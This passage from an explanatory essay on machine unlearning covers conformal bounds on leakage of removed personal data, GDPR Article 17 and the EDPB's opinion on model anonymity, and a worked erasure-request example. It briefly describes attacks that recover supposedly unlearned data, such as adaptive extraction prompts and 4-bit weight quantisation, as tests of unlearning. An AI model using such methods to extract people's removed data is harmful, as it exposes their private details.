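With n photographs, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. For a new photograph, the operator lists every label that scores 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the new photograph comes from the same source, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores, so the correct label makes the list at least 80% of the time.

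Suppose the model has unlearned a photograph of a dog and gives it probabilities of 0.55 for wolf, 0.35 for dog and 0.10 for fox. An accuracy test would count the photograph as forgotten because the top guess is wrong, but "dog" is still on the list. Alkhatib and colleagues report this effect in a model retrained on ImageNet without the forget set. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 84% to 33%, while the share of images whose correct label was missing from the list rose only from 6% to 8%. They regard this as a failure of the retrained model, but it can't be one under Yoon and colleagues' definition, which uses the retrained model as the standard.

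The two definitions can require opposite results. Retrained networks in the NeurIPS 2023 competition classified 85.6% of the forgotten faces correctly, so they would fail the second condition for any β above 0.144 if "acceptable" meant correct. A model that met the condition at β = 0.9 would be wrong on at least 90% of those faces, which would help an attacker work out whose photographs the operator had removed.

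The same calculation can limit how much a reply leaks. Suppose the operator draws 99 prompts at random from those that users send about a removed person, and scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much removed information it reveals. With α = 0.01, the threshold is the 99th score in ascending order, which is the highest. If that score is 0.15, the reply to the next prompt from the same source will score above 0.15 with probability at most 1%. With only 98 prompts, the threshold would still be the 99th score, which does not exist, so there is no bound.

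That 1% is an average over all the samples of 99 prompts that the operator might have drawn, and the rate for a particular sample can be higher. For the sample actually drawn, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%.

### When users choose their own prompts

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new prompt must be as likely as any of the test prompts to have appeared at any place in the sequence. Ordinary traffic may nearly meet this condition for a while, but prompts from a user who rewrites a question after each refusal do not, because each new prompt depends on what failed before.

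In Rybak and colleagues' recovery experiments, the 5% limit held for plain questions but failed for extraction prompts with every unlearning method. If plain questions leaked 1% of the time, extraction prompts leaked 60%, and one prompt in twenty was an extraction attempt, the overall rate would be about 4%.

Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to versions of conformal prediction that tolerate a change in the inputs. Those versions require some information about the change, such as a limit on its size, and an attacker has no reason to stay within such a limit. The operator can include extraction prompts in the test sample, but the bound then covers only attacks like those.

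The bound also covers only a single reply, so a user who keeps asking is more likely to see a leak. And it averages over people. If a test covers 100 people equally, a 1% leak rate could mean the model reveals one person's details every time and nobody else's.

An output guarantee is still worth having when the operator controls access to the model. Customers can understand the measured rate, and outsiders can check it without seeing the training data. The operator should publish the rate and how it sampled the prompts. Once people can download the weights, a rate measured through the operator's service is weak evidence of what they can extract.

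### What European data-protection law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, with exceptions such as legal obligations and some research. Bogen and colleagues say it is still under debate whether this right extends to models trained on the data, though machine-learning papers often assume it does. They think that requiring a company to destroy a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data.

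The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent in applying the GDPR, addressed part of the question at the Irish regulator's request. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that a model that stores weights instead of records is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. If somebody can extract that data by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

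For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting the data of anyone in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider the cost and time an attempt would take, the available technology and who has access. They may expect less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

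In the opinion, the EDPB wants the assessment to include direct access to the model, so filtering the model's replies is not enough. It treats successful tests as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, and it does not count a bare assertion of anonymity as evidence. For a published model, the means reasonably likely to be used probably include rounding the weights to 4 bits, which takes little skill and restored most of the removed knowledge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Because the conditions apply to any individual, a low average leak rate does not satisfy them.

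The EDPB's opinion gives output filters and training that attempts "to remove or suppress personal data" after the fact as examples of measures that can reduce the impact on individuals. Such measures may help a company show that people's rights do not override its interest in using the data, but the opinion does not treat them as making a model anonymous.

If a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, the people concerned can request deletion under Article 17, subject to its conditions. A regulator can also fine the developer or, without waiting for a request, order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and regulators may consider technical and financial feasibility and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

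Two rulings on search engines offer a partial comparison. In 2014, as Aslam and colleagues recount, Mario Costeja González won a case that made Google remove outdated information about his debts from its search results. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to make such removals on the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not worldwide. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest legal precedent for output suppression, because the court did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. The comparison is loose because a search engine can drop one link without changing the rest of its index, whereas a language model may give the same fact in answer to countless different questions.

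### Matching the remedy to the complaint

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression cannot substitute for each other. Suppressing outputs may be irrelevant if a person objects that a company used her data without consent. If she fears that strangers will learn her phone number, removing her data may not be enough, because a model can produce a number that was never in its training data. A model might also infer an illness by combining what a user types about her with what it learned from similar people.

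With either remedy, someone has to decide how much it covers. A request to remove a woman's photographs might cover only portraits of her, or also family pictures and street scenes with her in the background. Another problem with a filter is that it may have to store the information it blocks.

In a copyright dispute, a developer might retrain without an artist's work, show that the new model produces a similar picture, and argue that the work did not cause the original output. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning under US law, since copies or imitations of the work may remain in the training data. A different picture would not show that the work was responsible either, because two models trained on the same data can produce different pictures.

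Some uses of unlearning need much less evidence. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) examines the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. A developer who uses unlearning to undo the effect of mislabelled medical images has to show that accuracy improved, but needs no privacy guarantee for those images. Gradient ascent could be enough for this purpose. The paper leaves open whether a developer who corrects faulty training data must also correct a model already trained on them.

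Bogen and colleagues expect courts and regulators to accept reasonable best efforts where perfect results are impossible. An operator relying on that standard would need to explain why it chose one method over the others.

### One erasure request

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 customer-service conversations, and a former customer asks it to erase hers, which contain her address and details of an illness. Fine-tuning took 20 hours on machines that cost $30 an hour. The company kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and customers can reach the fine-tuned model only through the company's website.

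The company first has to find the data. Searching by account number turns up three conversations, but an employee may have copied her address into a fourth, and her husband may have mentioned her illness in one of his. The company then has five options.

| Option | Time and cost | What the company could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the saved copy | 20 hours, $600 | "We trained this model without your conversations" |
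| Retrain one of 10 shards | 2 hours, $60, if one shard holds all the conversations | The same, but only if the company had sharded the data before training |
| Certified unlearning | No published method gives a language model's own weights a useful bound | Nothing |
| Gradient ascent | Minutes | "The model did not reveal your details in these tests" |
| Output filter | A few hours | "Our website blocks replies that contain your address" |

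Gradient ascent is by far the cheapest way to change the weights, but testing the result properly removes that advantage. The test requires a retrained model for comparison, which costs $600 to produce, and the company could simply put that model into service. Even if the test went well, the company could claim less about the removed data than if it had used the retrained model.

The company should therefore switch on a filter the same day and retrain within the legal deadline. It should then delete the conversations and the old weights, including backups. If ten people ask in the same month, one retraining can serve them all at $60 each. Before removing the filter, the company should check whether the new model still gives her address, which could also appear in the original model's pretraining data. It can truthfully say that it fine-tuned the new model without her conversations, but it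 cannot promise that the model will never produce her address.

The answer changes if her details came from a web page in the pretraining data of a model that cost $50 million to train. Retraining for one request would be too expensive, and the developer can't shard the data after training. It can delete the page from its dataset and filter the model's replies. It can also lower the probability of her details with a short unlearning run, preferably NPO with a retain loss instead of plain ascent, and test the result with hostile prompts, compression and further training. The developer could then accurately tell her that it has deleted the page and blocked her details in its service, that the tests found leaks at a stated rate, and that traces may remain in the weights. A regulator would have to decide whether this satisfies Article 17.

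The developer can say that the next version will be free of her data only if it trains that version from scratch. One expert at the meeting that Gray and Smith describe expected developers to update existing base models more often as model families mature, and an updated model would inherit the old weights. If the developer publishes those weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.
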